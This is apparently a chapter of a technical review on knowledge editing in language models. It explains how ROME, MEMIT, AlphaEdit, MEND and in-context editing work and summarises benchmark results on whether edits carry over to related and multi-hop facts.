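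### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the network that matters most when a model recalls a fact. They ran each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the lost probability came back.

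Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward layers had a much larger effect than attention, so ROME edits a middle feed-forward layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J and reports surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where edits work.

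### Writing the new fact

A feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a key $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $Wk$, which the layer adds to the network's running computation. ROME treats $W$ as a store of associations:

$$WK\approx V$$

The columns of $K$ are all the keys in the store, and the columns of $V$ are the matching values. An edit that makes Ottawa the capital of Canada takes three steps.

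1. *Find the key.* The program runs the network on "Canada" after 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token. This average is $k_*$.
2. *Find the value.* With all weights frozen, the program searches for the layer output $v_*$ that makes "Ottawa" most probable after "The capital of Canada is". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Canada is a", so that Canada remains a country.
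3. *Change the matrix.* The new matrix must turn $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$. Among all matrices that do, ROME picks the one that fits the existing associations with the smallest squared error.

The third step has an exact solution. ROME adds this to $W$:

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The layer currently outputs $Wk_*$ for the key $k_*$, so the edit has to add $v_*-Wk_*$. The matrix $C=KK^{\top}$ describes which directions the stored keys tend to point in. Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that the output for $k_*$ changes by the full difference. Since $\Delta W$ is a column vector times a row vector, it has rank one and changes the layer's output only along the line of $v_*-Wk_*$.

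### What other keys receive

Suppose that all keys have length 1 and that $C$ is the identity matrix. The denominator is then 1, and another key $k'$ receives

$$\Delta W\,k'=(v_*-Wk_*)\,(k_*\cdot k')$$

For keys of length 1, the dot product $k_*\cdot k'$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and $k'$ gets that share of the change. Suppose also that the layer's output contains a score for each possible answer, and that the edit raises Ottawa's score by 2 and lowers Toronto's by 2.

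| Cosine with the edited key | Change in Ottawa's score | Change in Toronto's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the edited key) | +2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the right answer for $k'$ scores 1 point higher than Ottawa before the edit, it still scores higher afterward when the cosine is 0.2, but Ottawa scores higher when the cosine is 0.9.

In a real network, $C$ isn't the identity, and the share becomes $k'^{\top}C^{-1}k_*/k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. This reduces the influence of directions that many keys have in common. Take $k_*=(0.8,0.6)$ and $k'=(1,0)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. If $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, meaning that the stored keys tend to be larger in the first coordinate, the share drops from 80% to 38%.

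Facts about unrelated subjects therefore stay as they were by design. This is good for locality, but it makes the transfer that people want from finetuning unlikely. If Australia's key barely overlaps with Canada's, the model still outputs Sydney for Australia's capital. If the keys do overlap, the edit shifts the answer toward Ottawa, because nothing in the search for $v_*$ favoured Canberra.

The edit also reaches other facts about Canada, which it should leave unchanged. A model like GPT reads from left to right, so the key it computes at "Canada" cannot depend on the words that follow. "Canada's capital is" and "Canada's currency is" therefore produce the same key there, and both prompts receive the whole change. Whether the model still answers "the dollar" depends on whether later layers pick out the right information and on how well the search in the second step preserved the model's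 other associations with Canada.

### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the side effects of repeated edits add up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J. After the ROME edits, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, the method the paper introduces, the figures were 96.7% and 26.6%.

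MEMIT computes one update for a whole batch of facts:

$$\Delta W=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences that the layer still has to supply for them. $C_0$ is an estimate of the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require an exact fit. For example, for a single new key of length 1 with $C_0$ equal to the identity, the formula makes only half of the intended change.

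MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the internal vector that layer 8 should produce for each new fact. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which it edits to supply the rest. It recomputes the keys and the remaining difference after each layer, so later layers can make up for part of the shortfall from earlier ones.

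AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to rule out damage to other facts altogether. Let $K_0$ contain the keys of facts to protect, which they take from 100,000 Wikipedia triples. They multiply the update by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction in which these keys are large. In the exact case

$$\Delta P K_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the protected keys keep their old values. To build $P$, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, collect the rest as the columns of $\hat U$, and set $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$. The full update is

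$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}}=RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates.

Suppose the protected key is $(1,0)$ and the new key is $(0.6,0.8)$. Without the projection, and with $C$ as the identity, the protected key would receive 60% of the change. $P$ sets the first coordinate to zero, so the update can act only through the second. The protected key then receives none of the change, while the new key can still be edited through its second coordinate, 0.8. A new key of $(1,0)$ could not be edited, because $P$ would map it to zero.

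After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 on the CounterFact benchmark, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts and MEMIT on 65.7%. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, success fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points is large for a method with a proof that preserved knowledge stays intact, but the proof covers only the fixed sample of keys in $K_0$, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They obtained nearly the same scores and found that performance held up to 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000.

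Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found a more basic problem: at the default threshold, $P$ is almost the identity matrix. It removes only a few dozen directions, and switching it off made little difference to the scores on Llama 3. The penalty on large updates provided most of the protection. When they lowered the threshold so that $P$ removed more directions, the model preserved neighbouring facts better, but the edits failed much more often, evidently because the removed directions also carried information needed for the edits. Their alternative drops the projection and penalises changes more heavily for the weights to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. It raised the score on neighbouring facts in Llama 3 from 73.3% to 75.7%, with equally successful edits.

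### Which facts a rank-one edit disturbs

CounterFact's neighbouring facts have different subjects from the edited fact. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, also tested other facts about the same subject. They trained small transformers with 6, 12 or 24 layers only on facts built from 200 invented entities and 50 invented relations, until the models answered about 99% of all questions correctly. They could therefore tell exactly which facts each model had learned before an edit. They then used ROME to give facts a new object.

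After an edit, 99 to 100% of the facts that shared a relation with the edited one survived, but only 17 to 57% of those that shared its subject did. Deeper models lost more. In one set of invented facts, the survival rate for facts about the same subject fell from 48% with 6 layers to 17% with 24.

The overlap of keys predicts this pattern, and Takahashi and colleagues found that the update changed the edited layer's output more for facts with the same subject than for facts with the same relation. In a 6-layer model, the average change was 19.2 for the same subject and 3.8 for the same relation. In the 24-layer model where only 17% survived, the averages were 5.9 and 4.7, too close to explain the difference in survival on their own. How later layers process the change probably matters too.

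Facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relation was similar to the edited one. If real models behave the same way, editing Canada's capital is more likely to change the answer about its largest city than the answer about its anthem. In the networks that had a few highly connected entities, edits also did more damage when the subject had more facts, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the researchers measured damage over all facts, and a subject with more facts has more that an edit can damage.

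These models are far simpler than a chatbot. Every name was a single token, and ROME edited the first feed-forward layer instead of a middle one. But Ye and colleagues observed similar interference between facts about the same subject in recent chat models.

### Editors that are themselves trained

ROME's formula specifies in advance what an edit should preserve, whereas *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains a second set of networks to learn this from examples. Its method, MEND, starts from the gradient, the list of weight changes that ordinary finetuning on the new answer would make. For one token and one layer, the gradient is a product $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ describes how the error depends on the layer's output. MEND's networks turn the pair $(u,\delta)$ into a new pair $(\tilde u,\tilde\delta)$, whose product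 determines the edit. Working with two vectors instead of a full matrix keeps these networks small enough to train.

During training, the editor practises on many requests. Each one comes with a rewording $x'$ of the question, the new answer $y'$, and a randomly chosen question $x_{\text{loc}}$ that is very probably unrelated. The program applies the edit and computes the loss

$$L=-c\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

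The first term falls as the edited model becomes more likely to give the new answer to the rewording. The second measures how far the edit moves the model's probabilities for the unrelated question. The constant $c$, set to 0.1, balances the two terms. Training on this loss updates only the editor.

The researchers then tested MEND on requests it had not been trained on. With a T5 model of 2.8 billion weights, the edited model gave the new answer to 88% of the edited and reworded questions, compared with 58% after finetuning. The editor therefore generalised from old requests to new ones. This doesn't mean that the edited model has more knowledge, since every request supplies its own answer. After an edit about Canada, getting the model to answer Canberra for Australia takes a second request, and the second term of the loss trains the editor not to change the answer about Australia when it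 makes the Canada edit.

A MEND edit can also change a model's answers to related questions. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it named him as vice president too.

An editor can learn to change implied facts if its training rewards that. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rewordings in MEND's loss with questions about consequences. For example, if the new fact was that an invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, the question could be what currency is used in Jacobson's country of birth. On new stories about things and relations from the editor's training, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 64.0%. When both the things and the relations were new, it rose only from 9.1% to 17.7%. A much larger editor with more training data reached 98.5% in the first case and 17.8% in the second,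 so the extra size and data made almost no difference when both were new.

### Finetuning and in-context editing

The simplest alternative is to finetune the model on the one new answer. Meng and colleagues compared finetuning a single layer with ROME on GPT-2 XL, using false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The first two columns show how often (in %) the model found the new answer more probable than the old one. The third shows how often the old answer remained more probable for other subjects it is true of, such as other physicists.

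| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on this benchmark | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain finetuning spread the new answer too widely, and limiting the weight changes kept it from carrying over to reworded questions. Training MEND on the benchmark fixed its answers to reworded questions but made it wrongly change answers about similar subjects, probably because the unrelated questions in its training were chosen at random and gave it little practice in leaving similar subjects alone. ROME did best overall, but the test includes no other facts about Pierre Curie, which ROME is most likely to disturb.

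In-context editing leaves the weights untouched. The system puts an editing text in front of the user's question, which *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) writes as

$$p_{\text{edit}}(s,r,o')\oplus p(s,r)$$

Here $s$, $r$ and $o'$ are the subject, the relation and the new object, $p(s,r)$ is the question, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. The editing text can be just the new fact, as in the ICE method that *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses. Other versions add worked examples, some of which show when to keep an old answer. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that such examples improve locality, but that too many unhelpful ones can make the model return to its outdated answer.

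A model can reason much more easily with a fact in its prompt than with one that an edit has written into its weights. In the *PropMEND* experiments, a model given the new fact before the question scored 63.1% on familiar kinds of consequences and 51.9% when the entities and relations were both new to the editor. But its accuracy on plain questions about the real entities in the second group fell from 91.1% to 81.5%. The correction also lasts only while the text is in the prompt, so the system has to recognise every question that needs it.

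### Changes that the request leaves open

An ideal edit changes every answer that depends on the old fact and no others. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both requirements in its definitions. But an edit request contains only a subject, a relation and a new object, so the editing method needs another way to determine which answers depend on the old fact. The overlap between keys is a poor guide to this, as four questions about an edit from Toronto to Ottawa show.

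| Question | Subject in the question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| What is Canada's currency? | Canada | No |
| On which river does Canada's capital stand? | Canada | Yes, to the Ottawa River |
| Ottawa is the capital of which country? | Ottawa | Yes, to Canada |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Australia | No, if the goal is locality |

The first two questions both contain the edited subject, so a ROME edit can affect both answers, although only one should change. The edit makes the word "Ottawa" more likely, which helps with the river question only because the river and the city share a name. If the question were who is mayor of Canada's capital, the same edit would make a wrong answer more likely. The third question has a different subject, and the edit may not affect its answer at all. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction only, and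 that changing a fact and its reversal takes two edits. The fourth answer should not change, and ROME handles this case best.

Ye and colleagues explain why better optimisation can't solve this by itself. The request specifies the answer to one prompt. Infinitely many models give that answer but differ on other prompts, and fitting the request alone doesn't determine which of them the edit produces. For example, a model that has learned Canada's new capital fits the request, but so does one that answers "Ottawa" whenever Canada comes up. Which model a developer gets depends on the design of the method, such as ROME's restriction to one layer or MEND's training examples, and even on incidental settings such as the learning rate.

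Sometimes even a person can't tell what else an edit should change. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also move it to France, but it's unclear whether the architect should stay the same.

A developer can remove some of the ambiguity by adding consequences to the edit request, for instance that Canada's capital stands on the Ottawa River. That statement then becomes one of the corrected facts, so a right answer about the river is no longer evidence that the correction spread to facts outside the request.

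## Do edits reach the facts that follow from them?

When an edit request contains only the new fact, researchers can test whether the edit carries over to the fact's consequences by asking the model about them. Cohen and colleagues did this in 2023 with a benchmark called RippleEdits. Their results contributed to what Ye and colleagues describe as the field's consensus, that edits hardly generalise beyond the inserted fact. In October 2026 Ye and colleagues challenged that consensus with tests in which edited models answered as chatbots.

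### Six tests for one edit

RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata. Its abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the three groups in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. In the last two groups, each edit replaces a true answer with a false one, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions, grouped under six criteria.

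Cohen and colleagues edited four models, with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, using ROME and in some cases MEMIT or MEND. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand, so that a model wouldn't fail merely because it lacked the second fact in a chain. For comparison, they tried in-context editing, where they began the prompt with an instruction to imagine the new fact.

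The table illustrates the criteria with the paper's example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last two columns show accuracy (in %) for LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, over all edits about popular subjects.

| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
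| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | The list now includes Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one, since Prince founded it | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson | 100 | 100 |
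| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 20.6 | 78.0 |

On the first three criteria, which test implied facts, ROME averaged 25.2% and the prompt 70.0%. Over all six criteria, the averages were 49.4% and 81.3%. The six-criteria average overstates how well ROME handled implied facts, because it includes questions that only use another name for the edited subject and questions whose answers should stay the same.

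ROME also changed answers that it should have left alone. LLaMA had answered the relation-specificity questions correctly before the edits but got only 20.6% of them right afterwards. This is consistent with Takahashi and colleagues' later finding that editing small models damaged other facts about the edited subject.

Cohen and colleagues then looked at 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. Only about a fifth of the wrong answers were the same as before the edit. In 45% of cases the model gave no clear answer, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it gave a wrong name or wrote unrelated text. So the edits had usually changed the related answers without correcting them.

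Models got the consequences of an edit wrong more often when its subject was popular. When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. Larger models got more of the consequences of ROME edits right. When the new fact was given in the prompt instead, size mattered less, and LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

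### Chains and reversals

RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit. MQuAKE, a benchmark that another team published at about the same time, concentrates on multi-hop questions, which use the edited fact as one link in a chain. The question about which river Canada's capital stands on is an example. According to Ye and colleagues, MQuAKE also found that editing methods were unreliable on such questions.

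Models also often fail to reverse a fact, even though this doesn't require combining it with a second fact. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, using ordinary finetuning instead of editing to train six chat models on facts about invented celebrities. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in %. Open questions are scored by the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response, and multiple-choice questions by accuracy with four options.

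| Order in training | Type of question | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Open | 91.5–97.4 | 0.3–3.9 |
| Name first | Multiple choice | 65.3–74.7 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Open | 4.9–11.1 | 84.6–94.2 |
| Description first | Multiple choice | 24.2–28.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

A model trained on a sentence identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of a film could hardly ever name her when asked who directed it, but it could usually pick her name from four options. Its failure on open questions therefore doesn't mean it had learned nothing about the reversed fact. It needed to see the name before it could recall the description.

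The models in the last row could name the person when asked directly, but did no better than chance when choosing from four names. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When prompted to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models mostly produced facts with a name as the subject. For celebrities whose description had come first, the models couldn't recall the description from the name, so they sometimes attached it to a wrong name from the list. Co-occurrence alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, because each name had appeared with its description in both.

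ROME's edits have a similar weakness, since they too work in one direction only.

### From recalling an update to using it

Newer models and methods have not closed the gap between recalling an edited fact and using it. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) turned the results of cancer trials into 6,196 updates, each stating whether one treatment is superior, inferior or no different to another for the same condition. They tested 283 updates from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to know. They applied these in 48 weekly batches to five chat models with 4 or 8 billion weights, using 12 different methods.

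They then asked about each comparison in five forms, each further from the one used in the update. The first test repeated the original question, and the second reworded it. The third swapped the two treatments, so a correct answer of "inferior" had to become "superior". The fourth asked for the comparison in free text, and the fifth asked for a treatment recommendation without naming either treatment. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 gained or lost on each test.

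| Method | Original question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Free comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +59.4 | +1.8 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| MEMOIR | +57.7 | +51.5 | +13.7 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Finetuning (LoRA-Merge) | +65.0 | +54.8 | +31.0 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| MEMIT | −8.4 | −12.6 | −18.2 | −66.3 | −29.9 |
| Correct comparison in the prompt | +65.0 | +59.6 | +19.7 | +21.5 | +49.2 |

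GRACE responds only to inputs close to the original question, so it failed when the wording changed. MEMOIR, which stores edits in a separate memory, handled new wordings much better. LoRA-Merge, which finetunes small added matrices and then merges them into the model, carried over best to swapped treatments. MEMIT's losses are weak evidence about implied facts, because the long series of updates had damaged the models' general abilities.

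The finetuned model seems to have learned something about how swapping the treatments in a comparison changes the answer. If it had only repeated the label from training, it would have been right only on comparisons that found no difference, which make up 43% of the benchmark. The models scored about 40% on swapped questions before any update, so repetition would have added only a few points instead of 31. These questions name both treatments, unlike Lin and colleagues' open questions, and this probably makes the reversal easier.

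On the last two tests, none of the methods that store updates in the model helped much. The free comparison requires no new fact, so this is partly a failure on reworded facts. The scoring may hide small improvements, because a judge model gave partial credit for plausible wrong answers and the average score was already 67% before the updates. But putting the correct comparison in the prompt did raise scores, so there was still room to improve.

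Thede and colleagues summarise those gains as 20 to 50 points, but their full results vary more. Across the five models, including the correct comparison in the prompt added 7.5 to 28.7 points on free comparisons and 20.1 to 49.2 on recommendations. On swapped treatments, the effect ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 28.1. A real system would also have to find the right evidence first. A standard keyword search ranked it in the top three results for 40% of the original questions, but for none of the requests for a recommendation, since these didn't name the treatments.

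To see whether the gap was specific to medicine, Thede and colleagues repeated the test with four methods on WikiBigEdit, a collection of changing Wikidata facts. MEMIT raised accuracy by 38.1 points on the edited questions and 22.8 points on rewordings. The other three methods raised accuracy on the edited questions by 42 to 76 points. None of the four methods raised accuracy on multi-hop questions.

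### Old and new beliefs side by side

An edited model can also give the new answer to one question and the old answer to another. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts about biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, from broad concepts such as the DNA double helix down to details such as its year of discovery. They edited facts at each level with AlphaEdit, then asked direct, reversed and multi-hop questions with four options each.

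As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, while answers to reversed questions stayed fairly stable. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models still contained knowledge that contradicted the edit. In their example, a model gives Paris as the capital of Germany in one context and as the capital of France in another. Historical facts were harder to update than facts in the other subjects.

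These results need some caution, because much of the accuracy that Luo and colleagues plot lies between 15 and 35%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Differences of a few points could come from a preference for certain options or from damage to the model. Their tests with open questions are easier to interpret. With GPT-4o as the judge, they found rates of 35% for unwanted changes to related facts after editing and 30% for contradictions. A method originally designed to make models forget facts had much lower rates, 15% and 12%, but it also left more of the old knowledge in place.

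### Facts that need their original context

A model may sometimes miss the consequences of a corrected fact because it can't reliably recall the fact itself. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on passages that each stated several facts, then asked about the facts one by one. The models answered much less accurately about facts from later in a passage. One measure of overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56%.

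To find out why, Zhou and colleagues put the preceding part of the passage before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely. The model had stored the fact but needed the earlier text to recall it. For example, a model might learn from a passage about Lionel Messi's life that he won the 2022 World Cup, yet fail to recall this when the question doesn't begin with his date of birth.

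They also prove that this can happen in a simplified transformer when almost all the attention goes to two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one that merely appears nearby in the training text. The training step then ties the answer to the combination of the two. If the nearby token is missing later, the network goes back to whatever it associated with the relevant token before training.

Splitting the passages into single sentences slightly improved recall of the later facts but reduced recall of the early ones, perhaps because a sentence on its own may not make clear who "he" is. Training on paraphrases of the passages reduced recall throughout.

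Their own remedy, COIN, adds a penalty to the training loss. At every position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens, it compares the model's prediction from the whole preceding text with its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

COIN's penalty is small when the distant text doesn't change the prediction. Zhou and colleagues report that COIN reduced the models' reliance on context by 45.2%. It also did better than the other methods they tested on multi-hop questions about edited triples, which makes sense if a model has to recall the edited fact in a new setting before combining it with another fact.

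### Multi-hop answers in ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues suspected that most tests of edited models kept the models from reasoning. These tests had the model complete a sentence, whereas users ask a chatbot a question and let it explain its answer. To compare the two formats, they used EVOKE, a benchmark that draws partly on RippleEdits. They edited one fact at a time in four chat models, using finetuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT.

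In one example, the edit changes Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The completion tests check whether "Philadelphia" has become more probable than the right answer to other questions. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the four models, made this kind of error.

| Text to complete | Right answer | Unedited | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
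| The profession of Spike Hughes is | Musician | 6.3 | 75.3 |
| Max Mosley originates from | London | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | Cheesesteaks | 5.5 | 28.6 |

On other questions about the same subject, MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases for three of the models, and in 89% for the smallest. The model wouldn't necessarily output "Philadelphia" when asked about Hughes's profession, since a third answer might be more probable than both. But the edit linked the new answer to the subject far more broadly than it should have.

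Part of the problem is that MEMIT normally searches for the new internal vector in large steps, which makes the vector unusually long. Ye and colleagues cut the steps to a fiftieth of their usual size and allowed more of them. On Llama 3.1, this limited the spread of the new answer better than MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that some of the same researchers had designed earlier for that purpose.

In the chat test, the models received the same multi-hop questions as ordinary user messages, with no instruction to reason. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each response from 0 to 5 according to whether it reasoned correctly from the new fact. The table gives these factuality scores, rescaled to 0 to 100.

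| Model | Unedited | Finetuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT scored far higher than the earlier consensus would suggest. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, the model usually either carried the new fact through to the end or didn't use it at all. Of its responses, 56.7% got the full 5 points and 24.2% got 0. In one response that scored 0, an edited model stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

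Ye and colleagues explain the successes by treating each relation as a function. The question about the river on which Canada's capital stands asks for

$$\varphi_{\text{river}}\big(\varphi_{\text{capital}}(\text{Canada})\big)$$

The edit only has to change $\varphi_{\text{capital}}(\text{Canada})$ to Ottawa. The model can already name the river Ottawa stands on, and other training has enabled it to combine two facts.

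Most of the successful answers included these steps in writing. Qwen3.5-9B wrote out the first step and then the second for 81.3% of the questions it answered correctly after ROME edits, compared with 75% before editing. Once the model has written that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, the new fact is part of the text it continues from, much as if it had been supplied in the prompt, the method that did best on RippleEdits. Some correct answers came without written steps, though, so writing them out can't be the whole explanation. A chat test that forbade written steps would show how much they matter.

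The link between these results and a model's general ability is weaker than Ye and colleagues suggest. MEMIT's scores rise from 47 to 61 as the models get stronger, and ROME's rise in the same order. But the model with half a billion weights already reaches most of the top score, and the scores for finetuning and MEND don't rise steadily. Four models from different families are also too few to separate the effect of ability from that of other differences between the models.

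Unedited models score low by design because the judge gives 0 to any answer based on the old fact, so the unedited Qwen3.5-9B's score of 6.4 doesn't mean it was bad at multi-hop questions. The judge's marks correlated closely with human marks on 100 responses (0.88). However, some questions are poor tests of the edit. For example, one edit changes an official language from English to German, but the question is about the language family, which is Germanic in both cases.

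The completion and chat tests also differ in both format and what they measure. The completion test measures whether the edit's new answer has displaced the right one, while the chat test measures whether the response reasons from the new fact. A model could do fairly badly on the first and well on the second. The over-broad link between Hughes and Philadelphia might even help in chat, since every multi-hop question about Hughes in this form needs Philadelphia as its middle step. Ye and colleagues didn't ask the edited chatbots about Hughes's profession, so the wrong answers that the completion test predicts might also appear in chat.

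The chat format does not always bring success either. Thede and colleagues also used it, and one of their two models on WikiBigEdit was the same Llama 3.1 that Ye and colleagues edited, but accuracy on multi-hop questions still didn't improve on average with MEMIT. The number of edits may explain part of the difference, because Ye and colleagues tested each edit on its own, whereas *MedKIT* studies a continuing series of updates. The scoring also differed. Thede and colleagues required the exact answer on WikiBigEdit, while Ye and colleagues gave credit for reasoning from the new fact. Repeating the chat test after a few hundred edits, with both scoring methods, would help show which of these differences matters.

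Even successful chat answers can contain new errors. After an edit changed a German railway station's location to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed Switzerland's official languages but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which the edit had not mentioned.

### Editing the consequences too

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model to infer what follows from an edit can work out some of the consequences first and edit them in too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automates this.

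1. *Find possible rules.* A program searches Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same answer as a single relation. For example, a person's father's spouse is often that person's mother.
2. *Check the rules.* A language model judges each rule, and the program keeps those that it considers true or usually true. In one comparison this left about 180 rules out of 3,120 candidates.
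3. *Derive new facts.* Suppose an edit changes who Alice's father is. The program asks the model being edited who the new father's spouse is. If the answer is Mary, the derived fact is that Alice's mother is Mary.
4. *Edit everything together.* An ordinary editing method inserts the requested fact and the derived facts in one batch.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. The table shows accuracy (in %) for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, without and with ChainEdit.

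| Editing method | The edited fact | Logical generalisation | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 → 90.0 | 18.6 → 58.7 | 34.3 → 37.4 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 → 98.2 | 19.3 → 61.5 | 33.2 → 39.5 |
| LoRA finetuning | 100.0 → 99.9 | 23.7 → 65.7 | 41.7 → 51.0 |

Logical generalisation improved by about 40 points with every method. With MEMIT, this improvement came with more failed edits, because several facts about the same subject share a key and interfere with one another when edited in the same batch. MEMIT-Merge, a version the same group designed to handle these conflicts, avoided most of these extra failures.

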